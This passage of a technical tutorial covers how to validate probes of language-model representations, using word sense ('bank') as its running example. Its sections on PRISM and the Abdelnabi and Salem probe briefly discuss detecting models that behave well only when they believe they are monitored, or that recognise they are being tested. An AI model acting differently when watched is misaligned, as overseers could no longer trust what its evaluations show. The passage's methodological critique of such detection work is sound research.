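The majority baseline gets 28 of the 40 right by always answering "financial". When two classifiers face the same sentences, only the sentences that exactly one of them gets right can tell them apart. Here the probe alone is right on nine river sentences, and the baseline alone on one financial sentence. If the two were equally good, each of these ten sentences would be as likely to favour one as the other, like a coin toss. With $b$ sentences that only the first classifier gets right and $c$ that only the second does, the exact paired test gives

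$$p = \frac{2}{2^{b+c}} \sum_{k=0}^{\min(b,c)} \binom{b+c}{k}$$

For $b = 9$ and $c = 1$, $p$ is about 0.02 (assuming independent sentences), so the probe has probably learned something that varies from sentence to sentence, though this comparison can't show what.

Another check is to shuffle the labels, retrain the probe and score it again, several hundred times. Balanced accuracy should then average about 50%, and the real score should exceed nearly all the shuffled ones. Each round should repeat every step, including the choice of layer, so that the shuffled scores show how high a score luck and tuning alone can produce.

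Shuffling the labels also exposes some mistakes in the procedure. *PRISM* (2026), a study of probes meant to detect when a model behaves well only because it believes it is being watched, describes one. Some researchers subtract each class's average vector before cross-validation. If those averages include the test vectors, the subtraction moves every test vector towards the other class, which can lower a simple probe's accuracy below chance. With shuffled labels, the average score would then differ from 50%.

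Shuffling the labels can't reveal a confound, meaning a property that goes along with the sense and lets a classifier succeed without detecting the sense itself. Suppose "river" occurs near "bank" in most of the river sentences, and the probe detects only that word. After shuffling, "river" is equally common with both labels, so the probe's accuracy falls to 50%. It would also fall to 50% if the probe had detected the sense, because shuffling breaks every link between the vectors and the labels.

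### Control tasks

A powerful probe might learn the task by memorising words. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and kept it the same in all sentences. They were probing for part of speech, so "dog" might count as a preposition wherever it occurred. A probe can predict such labels on new sentences only by recognising each word and remembering its label. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on this control task. Their results for vectors from ELMo, an older model, show how much it can vary:

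| Probe | Real labels | Control labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large network's extra 0.1 points on the real task are weak evidence of what the transformer encodes, since the network could have learned almost any labelling of the vocabulary. Dropout, the usual way to regularize such networks, did not reliably help.

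A control task depends on each word keeping the same random label wherever it appears. If every occurrence got a new random label, even the most powerful probe would score at chance on new sentences, because no rule would carry over to them. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) does not make this distinction when it defines a control task as assigning random labels to inputs.

In *Learning to Look at the Other Side*, Feng, Ma and colleagues (2025) used randomly sampled labels to check probes on several tasks. On the Word-in-Context task, probes on BERT's vectors averaged 60.4% with real labels and 51.9% with random ones. Feng and colleagues concluded that their probes were highly selective. But if they sampled a label separately for each example, the random score had to be near 50% whatever the probe's capacity. And in one comparison, with vectors from a small Llama model,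 probes scored 56.8% with real labels and 56.1% with random ones, a difference of two test pairs out of 280.

Hewitt and Liang's task doesn't work for a probe on "bank" alone, because every example would get the same label. A useful substitute is to give each document a random label. If a probe can predict these labels on other sentences from the same documents, it is recognising the documents. A grouped split prevents this leak.

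Control tasks have drawn two criticisms that bear on word senses. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that a control task always gives "love" the same label, either noun or verb, so the ideal solution is pure memorisation. Sense classification is the opposite, because the same word takes different labels. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success on random labels is due to the probe alone. A probe that had looked the most selective by other evidence reached 74.5% on the control task, which would have made it the least selective. The vectors encode which word is present, so a good control score partly reflects the vectors.

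Instead of relying on accuracy alone, *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) measures how compactly the labels can be transmitted to someone who has the vectors. A probe does worse on this measure if it needs many examples or a complicated rule.

High selectivity doesn't rule out confounds, although the 2026 survey treats it as a sign that the representation encodes the property. A probe that detects the context word "river" from the vector for "bank", rather than the sense of "bank", would also be highly selective.

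A control task can fail to reveal how much of a probe's score comes from word identity. In *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space*, Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026) probed layer 30 of Llama-3-8B for part of speech, after converting its vectors into a large set of features of which only a few are active at once. Accuracy was 88% with real labels and 54% when each word had a random one, and they concluded that word identity plays a minor role. Yet a probe on layer 0, which contains only word identity, also reached 88%. A probe has to memorise random labels word by word, but nouns have somewhat similar input vectors, so it can recognise a noun it has never seen. The control task ruled out memorisation of arbitrary labels, but most of the score could still have come from word identity.

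### Layer 0 and an untrained model

For a single word, layer 0 is the most informative of the easy comparisons. It contains the word's written form and, in some models, its position. If a probe on layer 0 beats the majority baseline for "bank", the written form or the position must correlate with sense in the data.

In an early example from machine translation, *Encoders Help You Disambiguate Word Senses in Neural Machine Translation*, Tang, Sennrich and Nivre (2019) trained a classifier to decide whether an ambiguous German noun matched a possible English translation, given a vector for each. The classifier was right 63.2% of the time with the noun's input vector, and 97.2% of the time with its vector from the last layer of a transformer's encoder, the part of the model that reads the German sentence. As Tang and colleagues note, a classifier with only the input vector can at best learn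 which sense is most frequent. The 34-point gain therefore depends on context.

Part of a high score may not reflect word sense. The experiment had 50,792 examples from only 7,359 sentences, and the test examples were selected at random, so nearly all of them must have shared a sentence with a training example. A classifier trained on encoder vectors can recognise a sentence from its training data, which a classifier trained on input vectors can't do.

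Layer 0 also doesn't show whether the model had to learn anything. A transformer with random weights still mixes the surrounding words into the vector for "bank", and a probe may be able to pick them out. Suppose that the words' input vectors are random and equally long, and that one untrained layer simply averages the vectors of a 20-word sentence. Take the dot product of this average with the vector $v$ for "river". If "river" is in the sentence, it contributes $\lVert v \rVert^2/20$. The other 19 words contribute noise with a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{19}\,\lVert v \rVert^2/(20\sqrt{768})$. The ratio of signal to noise is

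$$\sqrt{\frac{768}{19}} \approx 6.4$$

With enough data to find this direction, a probe could detect "river" with almost no errors in a model that has learned nothing about rivers. Hewitt and Liang therefore present control tasks as a complement to random models.

If the probe scores 90% on the trained model and 88% on several untrained ones, training has contributed very little that this test can measure. A large gap shows that training made the labels easier to predict, but the probe may be using topic rather than sense, because training also teaches a model that "canoe" and "river" belong to the same topic.

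### A classifier that sees only the surrounding words

The hardest baseline to beat is a bag-of-words classifier, which has no access to the model. It predicts the label from the words in the sentence, without their order. For a fair comparison, it should use the same training and test sentences as the probe, and for a left-to-right model it should receive only the words before "bank".

In the invented example, such a classifier gets 34 of the 40 test sentences right:

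| | Surrounding words right | Surrounding words wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Probe right | 32 | 4 |
| Probe wrong | 2 | 2 |

The probe is right in four of the six disagreements, so $p = 2(1 + 6 + 15)/64$, or about 0.69. The data give practically no reason to think that the vector for "bank" predicts its sense better than a list of the words around it, but six disagreements are too few to show that the two are equally good. If the same proportions held across all 200 sentences in cross-validation, the probe would be right in 20 disagreements and the word list in 10, and $p$ would be about 0.10. With 400 test sentences, the counts would be 40 and 20, and $p$ would be about 0.01.

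When several sentences come from one document, the comparison should resample whole documents. Similarly, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structured but Silent*, resampled whole families of related queries and each time recalculated the difference between two methods' successes on the same queries.

The baseline's score is an estimate, so subtracting it from the probe's score gives an uncertain measure of the model's own contribution. Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, tried to detect from a model's vectors whether it had seen test questions in training, after correcting for surface differences between seen and unseen texts. In one case the result had a $p$-value of 0.0075, which rose to 0.0745 once Braun included the uncertainty of the correction.

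Simple text classifiers have matched the accuracy of at least one published probe. *PRISM* re-examined a 2025 probe by Abdelnabi and Salem, which detects sentences in which a model shows awareness of being tested. The probe's reported accuracy was 95.1%, while a bag-of-words classifier on the same released sentences reached 96.5%. Its strongest features were "test", "hypothetical" and "testing". The released data had duplicates and near-identical pairs on both sides of the split, but removing the duplicates and keeping pairs together only lowered the bag-of-words accuracy to 96.0%. *PRISM* couldn't reproduce the original split exactly, so it couldn't run a paired test. It also leaves open whether the model has an internal representation of being tested. But the probe's 95.1% accuracy is not evidence of one, because a classifier can reach that accuracy using only the words in the sentences.

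Choo and colleagues, by contrast, found that probes outperformed text baselines. They probed four models for what a user's request requires, such as looking something up, calculating, or changing a record, using eight classes. The probes were 92.5 to 94.8% accurate, compared with 83.3 to 86.0% for three text baselines. The gap widened on 220 requests with misleading wording. For example, one request mentions a report titled "Current Stock", which suggests a live inventory, but the request already includes the number needed. On these requests, the probes were 58 to 62% accurate and the baselines 36 to 39%. The vectors evidently held something that the baselines could not extract from the text. However, the probes' accuracy fell by more than 30 points, so the misleading wording affected them too.

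These two results concern other properties, and neither predicts what would happen with "bank".

A text baseline also needs all the text that the model received. In its main experiment, *PRISM* trained probes to separate answers that two models gave under a "monitored" prompt from answers they gave under a "private" one. The probes reached AUROCs of 0.96 and 0.99, while classifiers on the text of the answers reached at most 0.68. The probes had an advantage because the text that distinguished the two conditions was in the prompt, which the baselines never received. *PRISM* found this by running the same comparison on refusals, which the probes separated perfectly even though the behaviour under study could not occur there.

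### Common confounds in sense data

Part of speech is the easiest confound to remove, because the researcher only has to separate the nouns from verbs, as in "she banked the cheque" or "the plane banked left". Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, for example, treat "brush" the noun and "brush" the verb as separate entries. Even among nouns, grammatical role can help predict the sense, since the financial "bank" can modify another noun, as in "bank manager", but the river "bank" rarely does. A classifier trained only on the word's grammatical role measures how well that role alone predicts the sense.

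A classifier can detect capitalisation and inflection at layer 0. Financial sentences contain names such as "Bank of England", and river sentences often have the plural, as in "the banks of the Seine". Keeping only sentences with the lower-case singular "bank" removes both differences but leaves fewer examples.

A word's position in the sentence is a less obvious source of a high score. In news reports, "bank" is often the subject and comes early ("The bank said on Monday"), whereas a river bank tends to come at the end, as the place where someone sits, stands or lands. Models can encode position strongly. Bondielli and colleagues found features that responded to the first word of a sentence, whatever it was. When the researchers added a prefix, these features responded to the new first word instead.

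A restricted shuffle can test for this. Suppose that "bank" comes early in 100 of the invented sentences, 95 financial and 5 river, and late in the other 100, 45 financial and 55 river. Answering "financial" for early and "river" for late gives a balanced accuracy of

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{95}{140} + \frac{55}{60}\right) = 79.8\%$$

An ordinary shuffle of the labels destroys the link between position and label, and the probe's accuracy falls to 50%. Shuffling labels only among sentences with the same position preserves that link, so a retrained probe can still reach about 80%. The original probe's 85.7% is only about 6 points above this second baseline, compared with about 36 points above the first.

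Fixed phrases can produce a high score almost by themselves. If 40 of the 60 river sentences contain "river bank" and no financial sentence does, a rule that checks only the preceding word gets $140 + 40 = 180$ of the 200 sentences right, or 90%, the same accuracy as the invented probe. Removing duplicate sentences doesn't help, because the phrase recurs in sentences that are otherwise different. The researcher can list the most frequent neighbours of "bank", leave out sentences with the most common phrases, and test again.

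Topic is the hardest to deal with because it runs through the whole document. One test, based on the same idea as the refusals in *PRISM*, uses a word whose sense doesn't change. The researcher takes occurrences of "large" from the same documents, labels each with the sense that "bank" has there, and trains a probe on the vectors for "large". If this probe also gets 90%, topic is enough to explain the original result. A lower score is harder to interpret. Tang and colleagues found that ambiguous nouns direct more attention to their context than nouns in general do, so the vectors for "bank" might contain more information about topic than those for "large".

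### When the context is the evidence

One fair objection to treating topic and companion words as confounds is that people also rely on them to understand "bank". Without any context, nobody could tell which sense a writer meant, so a model that uses "canoe" to recognise a river bank is working as it should.

Word sense differs from properties that lie outside the text. Braun requires that someone who sees only the texts be unable to tell the two groups apart. This is reasonable for detecting whether a model saw the texts in training, but it is impossible for word senses, because a reader who couldn't tell the groups apart couldn't label them.

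A tie with the surrounding-words classifier therefore doesn't show whether the vector encodes the word's sense. The vector might contain traces of "canoe" and "paddle" with nothing about which sense they suggest, or it might contain the sense the transformer inferred from them. To tell these cases apart, a researcher needs sentences in which the surrounding words alone suggest the wrong sense or no particular sense.

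The first kind crosses topic with sense:

| | River sense | Financial sense |
|---|---|---|
| River topic | The canoe drifted towards the muddy bank. | The fisherman sold his canoe and took the money to the bank. |
| Money topic | The accountants ate lunch on the grassy bank behind the tax office. | The accountants rang the bank about the loan. |

The researcher trains the probe on sentences where topic and sense agree, then tests it on sentences where they disagree. A probe that relies only on topic gets nearly all of the test sentences wrong, while one that relies only on sense keeps its accuracy. A score near 50% would suggest that the probe uses both. This test is demanding because topic and sense predict the training labels equally well, so the probe could learn either. A less demanding test trains the probe on equal numbers of all four combinations of topic and sense, and shows only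 whether the sense can be decoded when topic no longer predicts it.

The second kind uses the same words in a different order:

- He dropped the cheque at the shop and steered the boat to the bank.
- He steered the boat to the shop and dropped the cheque at the bank.

A bag-of-words classifier must give both sentences the same label, so it gets one of them right. Any score above 50% on such pairs must come from information about how the words fit together. The clues also precede "bank", so the pair works for left-to-right models. But in both sentences the nearest clue points to the correct sense, so a classifier could succeed using a vector that merely weights nearby words more heavily. A good set would include pairs in which the nearest clue points to the wrong sense. Both sentences of a pair should also stay on the same side of the train-test split.

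*On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (Rizwan, Haider and colleagues, 2026) uses a related design for whole sentences. Each item has a sentence, a paraphrase of it, and a distractor that shares many of its words but means something else. For "bank", an item might be "She fished from the bank", "She fished from the riverside" and "She phoned from the bank". A model succeeds if the sentence and its paraphrase have the closest vectors of the three. Models trained to compare meanings were nearly perfect when the distractor changed a name, but struggled when it changed only an attribute, such as a colour, or the relation between two objects.

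### One word or many

All these tests assume a separate classifier for each word. Every sentence given to the "bank" classifier contains "bank", so word identity can't help once the researcher has kept the spelling constant. When one classifier covers many words, word identity can account for most of the score.

Suppose a single classifier has to choose among the senses of 100 words, each with 140 sentences in one sense and 60 in another. The most frequent label overall covers only 140 of the 20,000 sentences, or 0.7%. A classifier that recognises the word but ignores the context can get 70% by always choosing that word's more frequent sense. This is far above 0.7% but doesn't show that the classifier can tell a word's senses apart, so the proper baseline is the most frequent sense of each word.

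Labels that many words share have the same problem. In one task, Feng and colleagues trained a probe on BERT's vectors to predict whether a verb describes something with duration. The probe was 91.7% accurate when BERT received the whole sentence and 83.0% accurate when BERT received only the verb, so the verb alone provided most of the information for the classification.

Ait Hou and Hwa measured how strongly word identity shapes a model's internal activity. Their subject is superposition, the hypothesis that networks store more concepts than they have neurons by letting neurons take part in several. A neuron that responds to both river banks and savings banks looks like evidence for this, but it may only be responding to the word "bank". They took 407 nouns and verbs from SemCor and compared pairs of sentences in four conditions:

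| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Same word | "bank" and "bank", both financial | "bank" (financial) and "bank" (river) |
| Different word | two synonyms | two unrelated words |

For each pair they computed the similarity between the activations of the neurons inside each layer's small network. Their main measure is

$$R_{\text{lex}} = \frac{M_{\text{same word, different meaning}} - M_{\text{different word, same meaning}}}{M_{\text{both same}} - M_{\text{both different}}}$$

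where $M$ is the average similarity in a condition. A positive value means that sharing a word makes activations more alike than sharing a meaning does. It was positive at every layer of all nine models, which ranged from 110 million to 70 billion parameters. In GPT-2, it fell from 0.74 in the first layer to 0.29 in the last.

If word and meaning contribute separate amounts $W$ and $S$ to the similarity, an assumption that Ait Hou and Hwa's checks support, then $R_{\text{lex}} = (W - S)/(W + S)$, and the word's share of the total is $(1 + R_{\text{lex}})/2$. That share is 87% in GPT-2's first layer and still about 65% in its last. Errors in SemCor's labels probably inflate these figures somewhat, because they put some pairs in the wrong category.

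They also looked for sense-selective neurons, meaning those whose average activations for a word's two senses differ by more than two standard deviations. In the three 12-layer models, between 0.49% and 0.88% of neurons in each layer met this standard. Some may have met it by chance, since each sense had only 5 to 15 sentences. If activations were normally distributed, about 1.3% of neurons would pass by chance with five sentences per sense, but only about 0.03% with ten.

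Logistic regression on the sense-selective neurons predicted the sense with 91.1% accuracy. Accuracy was 68.9% with random neurons and 41.9% with "sense-blind" neurons, whose average activations for the two senses were close. Classifiers identified the word itself with about 85% accuracy from any of the three groups. So information about a word's sense seems much more concentrated than information about the word itself, which is spread widely.

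These figures may exaggerate the contrast. If Ait Hou and Hwa selected the neurons using all the sentences, including those they later tested on, the selection would raise the first score and lower the last. A result below 50% fits that explanation. The gap was much smaller on CoarseWSD-20, which has more sentences per word: 89.8% for the most selective quarter of GPT-2's neurons, 88.3% for all of them, and 83.6% for the sense-blind ones.

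## Comparing layers and reading a low score

Suppose that a probe gets 75% of the "bank" sentences right at layer 2 of BERT and 90% at layer 8. Layer 8 still almost certainly contains no more information, in the technical meaning of the word, about the sense of "bank" than layer 2 does.

### The same information at every layer

The mutual information between a word's sense $T$ and its vector $R$ is

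$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R)$$

where $H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the sense before seeing the vector, and $H(T \mid R)$ is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. In the invented data, with 70% financial sentences, $H(T)$ is 0.88 bits. The model computes $R$ from the sentence $S$, and by the data-processing inequality no computation can add information about $T$, so $I(T;R) \le I(T;S)$.

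In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues assume that BERT never produces the same vector for two different occurrences. This is a mild assumption because, ignoring rounding, there are uncountably many possible vectors but only countably many sentences. A unique vector identifies its sentence, so someone with unlimited computing power could look up the sentence and work out the sense. The vector therefore contains exactly as much information about the sense as the sentence does. This should hold for "bank" from layer 1 onwards, since attention has mixed in the other words by then. In a left-to-right model, the vector contains as much information about the sense as the text up to and including "bank".

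A perfect probe would therefore get the same score at every layer above layer 0. That score would measure how well English sentences determine the sense of "bank", not any property of BERT. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers estimating mutual information should use the most accurate probe available, however complex, because an imperfect probe can only underestimate it. This contradicts the usual preference for simple probes.

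Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge that a model can make information easier to extract without adding any. Ease of extraction affected their own results. They compared multilingual BERT with static fastText vectors as sources of information about part of speech in eleven languages. In theory BERT's vectors can't contain less, because they also identify the word. Yet in six languages the estimate for BERT was slightly lower, by as much as 0.13 bits in Turkish. They attribute this to limited training data. Even deep networks, the best of 50 for each estimate, had failed to extract everything the vectors contained.

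A difference in accuracy between layer 2 and layer 8 therefore reflects how easily a particular classifier, trained on a particular amount of data, can identify a word's sense from each layer.

### Measuring "easily"

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, restrict the classifiers that an observer may use to a family $\mathcal{V}$, such as all linear ones. The remaining uncertainty is then whatever the best classifier $g$ in that family leaves:

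$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(T \mid R) = \inf_{g \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 g(T \mid R)\right]$$

The usable information is $I_{\mathcal{V}}(R \to T) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(T) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(T \mid R)$, where $H_{\mathcal{V}}(T)$ is the uncertainty left by the best classifier that ignores the vector. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible classifier, this is ordinary mutual information. With a smaller family, computation can increase the usable information. In Xu and colleagues' example, an encrypted message has the same mutual information with its topic as the decrypted text, but a reader can use only the decrypted text. *Data Checklist* (2024) points out that this doesn't violate the data-processing inequality, because decryption makes existing information more usable without creating any.

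A transformer layer can do something similar for word sense. Suppose each sentence has one clause about a boat and one about a cheque, and "bank" appears in one of them with the sense that fits that clause. Suppose also that at some layer one coordinate is $+1$ if the boat clause comes first and $-1$ otherwise, and another is $+1$ if "bank" is in the first clause and $-1$ otherwise. The sense is "river" when the product of the two coordinates is $+1$. If all four combinations are equally common, the best linear classifier does no better than chance, so the linearly usable information is 0 bits, although the mutual information is 1 bit. If the next layer computes the product and stores it in its own coordinate, the linearly usable information rises to 1 bit.

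The definition refers to the best classifier in the family, and finding it can take a lot of data. Xu and colleagues prove that the estimation error typically shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$ with $N$ examples, and that the bound on it is looser for more flexible families. Their proof also requires a limit on how extreme the predicted probabilities can be, which is a problem for Gaussian naive Bayes. If correlated coordinates lead it to give odds of $10^{23}$ to 1 in favor of the wrong sense, that one sentence adds 76 bits to the loss. Guessing at even odds gives a total loss of only 40 bits on the whole invented test set. Researchers should therefore recalibrate the probabilities before using them to estimate information.

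Description length takes the amount of data into account as well. Voita and Titov, in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, imagine that Alice and Bob both have the vectors, but only Alice has the labels and wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. In the online version of the code, she sends the first $t_1$ labels without any compression. Both then train the same probe on those labels, and Alice uses its predictions to compress the next block. They retrain on everything sent so far, and continue until Bob has all $n$ labels. With $K$ senses and $B$ blocks, the total length is

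$$L = t_1 \log_2 K + \sum_{b=2}^{B} \; \sum_{j \,\in\, \text{block } b} \log_2 \frac{1}{g_{b-1}(T_j \mid R_j)}$$

where $T_j$ and $R_j$ are the sense and vector of sentence $j$, and $g_{b-1}$ is the probe trained on all the blocks before block $b$. A label costs 1 bit if the probe gives it a probability of one half, and less if the probe gives it a higher probability.

Here is a small case with invented costs for the 160 training sentences, comparing two layers:

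| Block | Sentences | Layer 4, bits per label | Layer 8, bits per label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 20 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 40 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 80 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Total | 160 | 85 bits | 71 bits |

A code based only on the frequencies of the two senses, without the vectors, would need about 141 bits. By the last block, the probes at both layers predict equally well, so comparing only their final performance would show no difference. The 14-bit difference arises because the probe at layer 8 needs fewer examples to reach that performance.

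Real layers can differ in the same way. When Voita and Titov probed ELMo for part of speech, accuracy was 97.5% at layer 1 and 97.3% at layer 2, but the online code took 96 kilobits at layer 1 and 115 at layer 2, 20% more. A second version of the code, which counts the complexity of the probe instead of the data it needs, gave 85 and 103 kilobits. For a small set of sense labels, the order of the sentences would affect the result, so it makes sense to average over several orders. Each document should also stay within one block, or a probe could get a shorter code by recognising documents.

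### How training size moves the score

The gap between scores with plentiful and scarce data was very large in dmossing's study of "pack". The joined input vectors of the word and its two neighbours scored a perfect 1 with plentiful data but just above 0.6 on the distance measure, so later layers could improve only the distance score. The labels were parts of speech rather than senses, but the arithmetic behind the gap is the same for both.

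To compute the distance measure, take an occurrence $i$ and pair each other occurrence $j$ of its own class with each occurrence $k$ of the opposite class. Then count how often $j$ is closer to $i$ than $k$ is:

$$u_i = \frac{1}{n_{\text{same}}\, n_{\text{other}}} \sum_{j} \sum_{k} \mathbf{1}\left[r_{ij} < r_{ik}\right]$$

where $r_{ij}$ is the distance between $i$ and $j$. If the distances to the same class are 3 and 5, and those to the other class are 4 and 6, three of the four comparisons come out right and $u_i = 0.75$. The measure is the average of $u_i$ over all occurrences, and it equals the accuracy of a classifier trained on one example per class. dmossing illustrates it with pictures of birds and planes, some black and some white. A straight line may separate birds from planes perfectly, but a classifier trained on one black bird and one white plane may end up sorting by colour.

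A simple model shows how quickly accuracy improves with more training examples. Suppose the vectors of each sense are normally distributed with variance 1 in each of $d$ independent coordinates, and the true averages are a distance $D$ apart. A nearest-centroid classifier estimates each average from $m$ training examples.

1. Each estimated average has an error with variance $1/m$ per coordinate. The estimated difference between the averages is therefore $w = \delta + e$, where $\delta$ is the true difference, of length $D$, and $e$ is an error with variance $2/m$ per coordinate.
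2. The classifier multiplies a new vector by $w$ and checks on which side of the midpoint the result falls. On average, the result lies $D^2/2$ on the correct side.
3. Around that average, the result varies with a standard deviation equal to the length of $w$. The squared length is about $D^2 + 2d/m$, because each of the $d$ coordinates contributes an error of $2/m$.
4. Dividing the average by the standard deviation gives

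$$\text{accuracy} \approx \Phi\left(\frac{D^2}{2\sqrt{D^2 + 2d/m}}\right)$$

*High-dimensional classification using features annealed independence rules* (Fan and Fan, 2008) proves a more general version that allows different numbers of examples per class. The approximation ignores errors in the midpoint, which matter only when $m$ is very small. The assumption that coordinates are independent is more serious. If coordinates are correlated, the vectors vary mainly in a few directions, and $d$ should be closer to the number of those directions than to 768.

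With $D = 3$ and $d = 768$, the same vectors give an accuracy of about 64% with 10 examples per sense and 82% with 100, approaching 93% as $m$ grows. The table adds two more imaginary layers, one whose vectors vary in only 20 directions and one whose senses lie further apart.

| Examples per sense | $D=3$, $d=768$ | $D=3$, $d=20$ | $D=4$, $d=768$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 89% | 73% |
| 100 | 82% | 93% | 92% |
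| 1,000 | 92% | 93% | 97% |
| Unlimited | 93% | 93% | 98% |

With 10 examples per sense, the layer with 20 directions is clearly the best. With 1,000, it is 4 points behind the layer with $D = 4$. Two researchers could therefore disagree about the best layer because one had more labelled sentences. A researcher can check for this by retraining on a quarter and then half of the training documents. If accuracy is still rising when all the documents are used, a low score may mean only that there were too few sentences.

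The same model can account for the two scores for "pack". With one example per class, errors in the midpoint do matter, and the accuracy becomes $\Phi\left(D^2/(2\sqrt{2D^2+3d})\right)$. The joined vectors have $d = 3 \times 768 = 2304$ coordinates, so a score of 0.6 corresponds to a distance $D$ of about 6.5. At that distance, a classifier with unlimited training data would be right more than 99.9% of the time. Real input vectors aren't normally distributed, so this is only a rough fit.

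dmossing also found that after the first few layers, the vector for "pack" alone scores higher on the distance measure than the joined input vectors. The post's explanation is that BERT learns to ignore distracting variation in the neighbouring words. That may well be right, but part of the gain could come simply from having a third as many coordinates. In the model, going from 2,304 to 768 coordinates at the same distance raises the score from 60% to 67%.

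Coordinates that carry no information about the sense raise the error further, since they increase $d$ without increasing $D$. Fan and Fan simulated data with 4,500 coordinates, of which about 90 were informative, and 30 training examples per class. Naive Bayes with shared variances had an error rate of 25% with every coordinate and 1.5% with about 30 coordinates selected using the training data. Selecting coordinates might also help a sense probe trained on few examples, provided that the selection never uses the test sentences.

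Vijayakumar, van Genabith and Ostermann, in *Probing Context Localization of Polysemous Words in Pre-trained Language Model Sub-Layers*, had little data with real senses. They trained linear probes on three datasets. The first had short sentences in which the ambiguous word was always the second word, such as "The newspaper fired its editor in chief", and the middle and upper layers of BERT did best on it. The second had longer sentences from news and Wikipedia, and accuracy was about the same at every layer. The third was a subset of the second with a single sentence per word and sense, and the probes did very poorly on it.

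Vijayakumar and colleagues suggest several reasons for the weak results on longer sentences, including uneven numbers of examples per sense, the length of the context, and the difference between news text and the books on which BERT was trained. The poor score on the third dataset may have a simpler explanation. They split the data 80–20 into training and test sets. If each sense has only one sentence, the senses in the test set have no training examples. Unless different words share labels, no probe could predict those senses, so the poor score would not be evidence about BERT.

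### Other causes of a low score

**Large coordinates.** A few coordinates with very large values can dominate distances. *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (Scott, Pat and Liesaputra, 2026) reviews evidence that these "rogue dimensions" can make cosine similarity miss real structure. Suppose 767 coordinates vary with a standard deviation of 1 and one varies with a standard deviation of 10. That one coordinate makes squared distances between two vectors fluctuate by about 283, while all the others together add a fluctuation of only 78. A large coordinate that barely varies can also distort cosine similarity. If its value is always near 100, two otherwise unrelated vectors have a cosine similarity of about 0.93. Either problem can be checked for by standardising the coordinates using the training set, or removing the few largest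 ones, and then refitting the classifier.

**Rare senses.** A nearest-centroid classifier is biased against senses with few training examples. For a sense with $n$ examples, the error in the estimated average adds $d/n$ to its squared distance from new vectors. With the 112 financial and 48 river sentences of the invented training set, that is 6.9 and 16. The river average therefore gains about 9 more than the financial average, which for $D = 3$ cancels the whole difference of $D^2 = 9$ between the senses. According to Fan and Fan's general formula, the classifier would get 95% of financial sentences right but only about 50% of river sentences. Subtracting $d/n$ from each squared distance brings both to 79%. Researchers should therefore check the accuracy for each sense, and adjust the threshold on the training data, before they conclude that a model fails to represent a rare sense.

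**A probe can score low because its labels divide the data differently from the model.** Lee and colleagues found this in a small transformer trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes were only 62 to 75% accurate at telling whether a square held a black or a white piece, but reached 99% at telling whether the piece belonged to the player to move or the opponent. Colour depends on both ownership and whose turn it is, so it has the same product structure as the boat and cheque sentences. A sense inventory could have this problem too, if it merges uses that the model represents differently or splits uses that it represents alike. A good first step is to tabulate which senses the probe confuses. The next is to test merged or finer labels.

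A probe on "bank" may score low because the sense is easier to extract from another word's vector. This is unavoidable in a left-to-right model when the clue comes after "bank", because the vector for "bank" can't contain information from later words. Researchers can also train probes on the words after "bank" and on the end of the sentence. A high score there doesn't by itself show that the model has worked out the sense, since even the layer-0 vector for "canoe" is a good predictor of the river sense. A probe at another position should at least beat a classifier given only the words up to that point.

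A low score may come from testing the wrong layer. Accuracy can drop sharply between a model's middle and last layers, as Teglia and colleagues found for DeBERTa-v3. Cross-validation at every layer within the training set shows where accuracy drops and takes little compute.

### Layer profiles in different models

Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring layer-wise representations*, compared BERT, GPT-2, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 on English and Chinese homonyms, using a score based on the angles between vectors. They found that the best depth varied between model families. According to Scott and colleagues' summary of the results, separation between senses in the Llama and Qwen models rose and then fell in the late layers. Models that read in both directions represented homonyms better, though they also had access to more of the sentence.

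Other studies support this. Marques and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Liu and colleagues, which found that the best layers for word meaning in Llama-2 are around 6 to 8 out of 32, while later layers are usually more informative in BERT-like models. They also cite work by Skean and colleagues, who found that the training objective determines whether good representations are concentrated in a network's middle layers. Skean and colleagues used general benchmarks rather than ambiguous words.

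Scott and colleagues measured cosine distances between the vectors for the same word used in two senses, in three left-to-right models with 12, 28 and 64 layers. The distances were largest in the middle layers and smaller near the final layer. Some of their sentence pairs limit what these distances can show about sense. In "The bank of the river was muddy", the vector for "bank" can't depend on "river", which comes later, so its distance from the "bank" in "I need to go to the bank to deposit money" must partly reflect position and grammar.

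Models of the same size and general design can also differ. Ait Hou and Hwa report their measure $R_{\text{lex}}$ for each layer of several 12-layer models. A lower value means that the similarity between activations depends more on meaning relative to word identity.

| Layer | GPT-2 | BERT | ELECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| 4 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| 7 | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.25 |
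| 10 | 0.46 | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| 12 | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.54 |

GPT-2 and BERT reach their lowest values in the last layer, after a temporary rise. ELECTRA reaches its lowest value at layer 7 and then rises most of the way back. ELECTRA's training may explain this rise. BERT and GPT-2 learn to predict words, but ELECTRA's last layer only has to support a decision about whether a word has been swapped, and the word's identity is useful for that decision.

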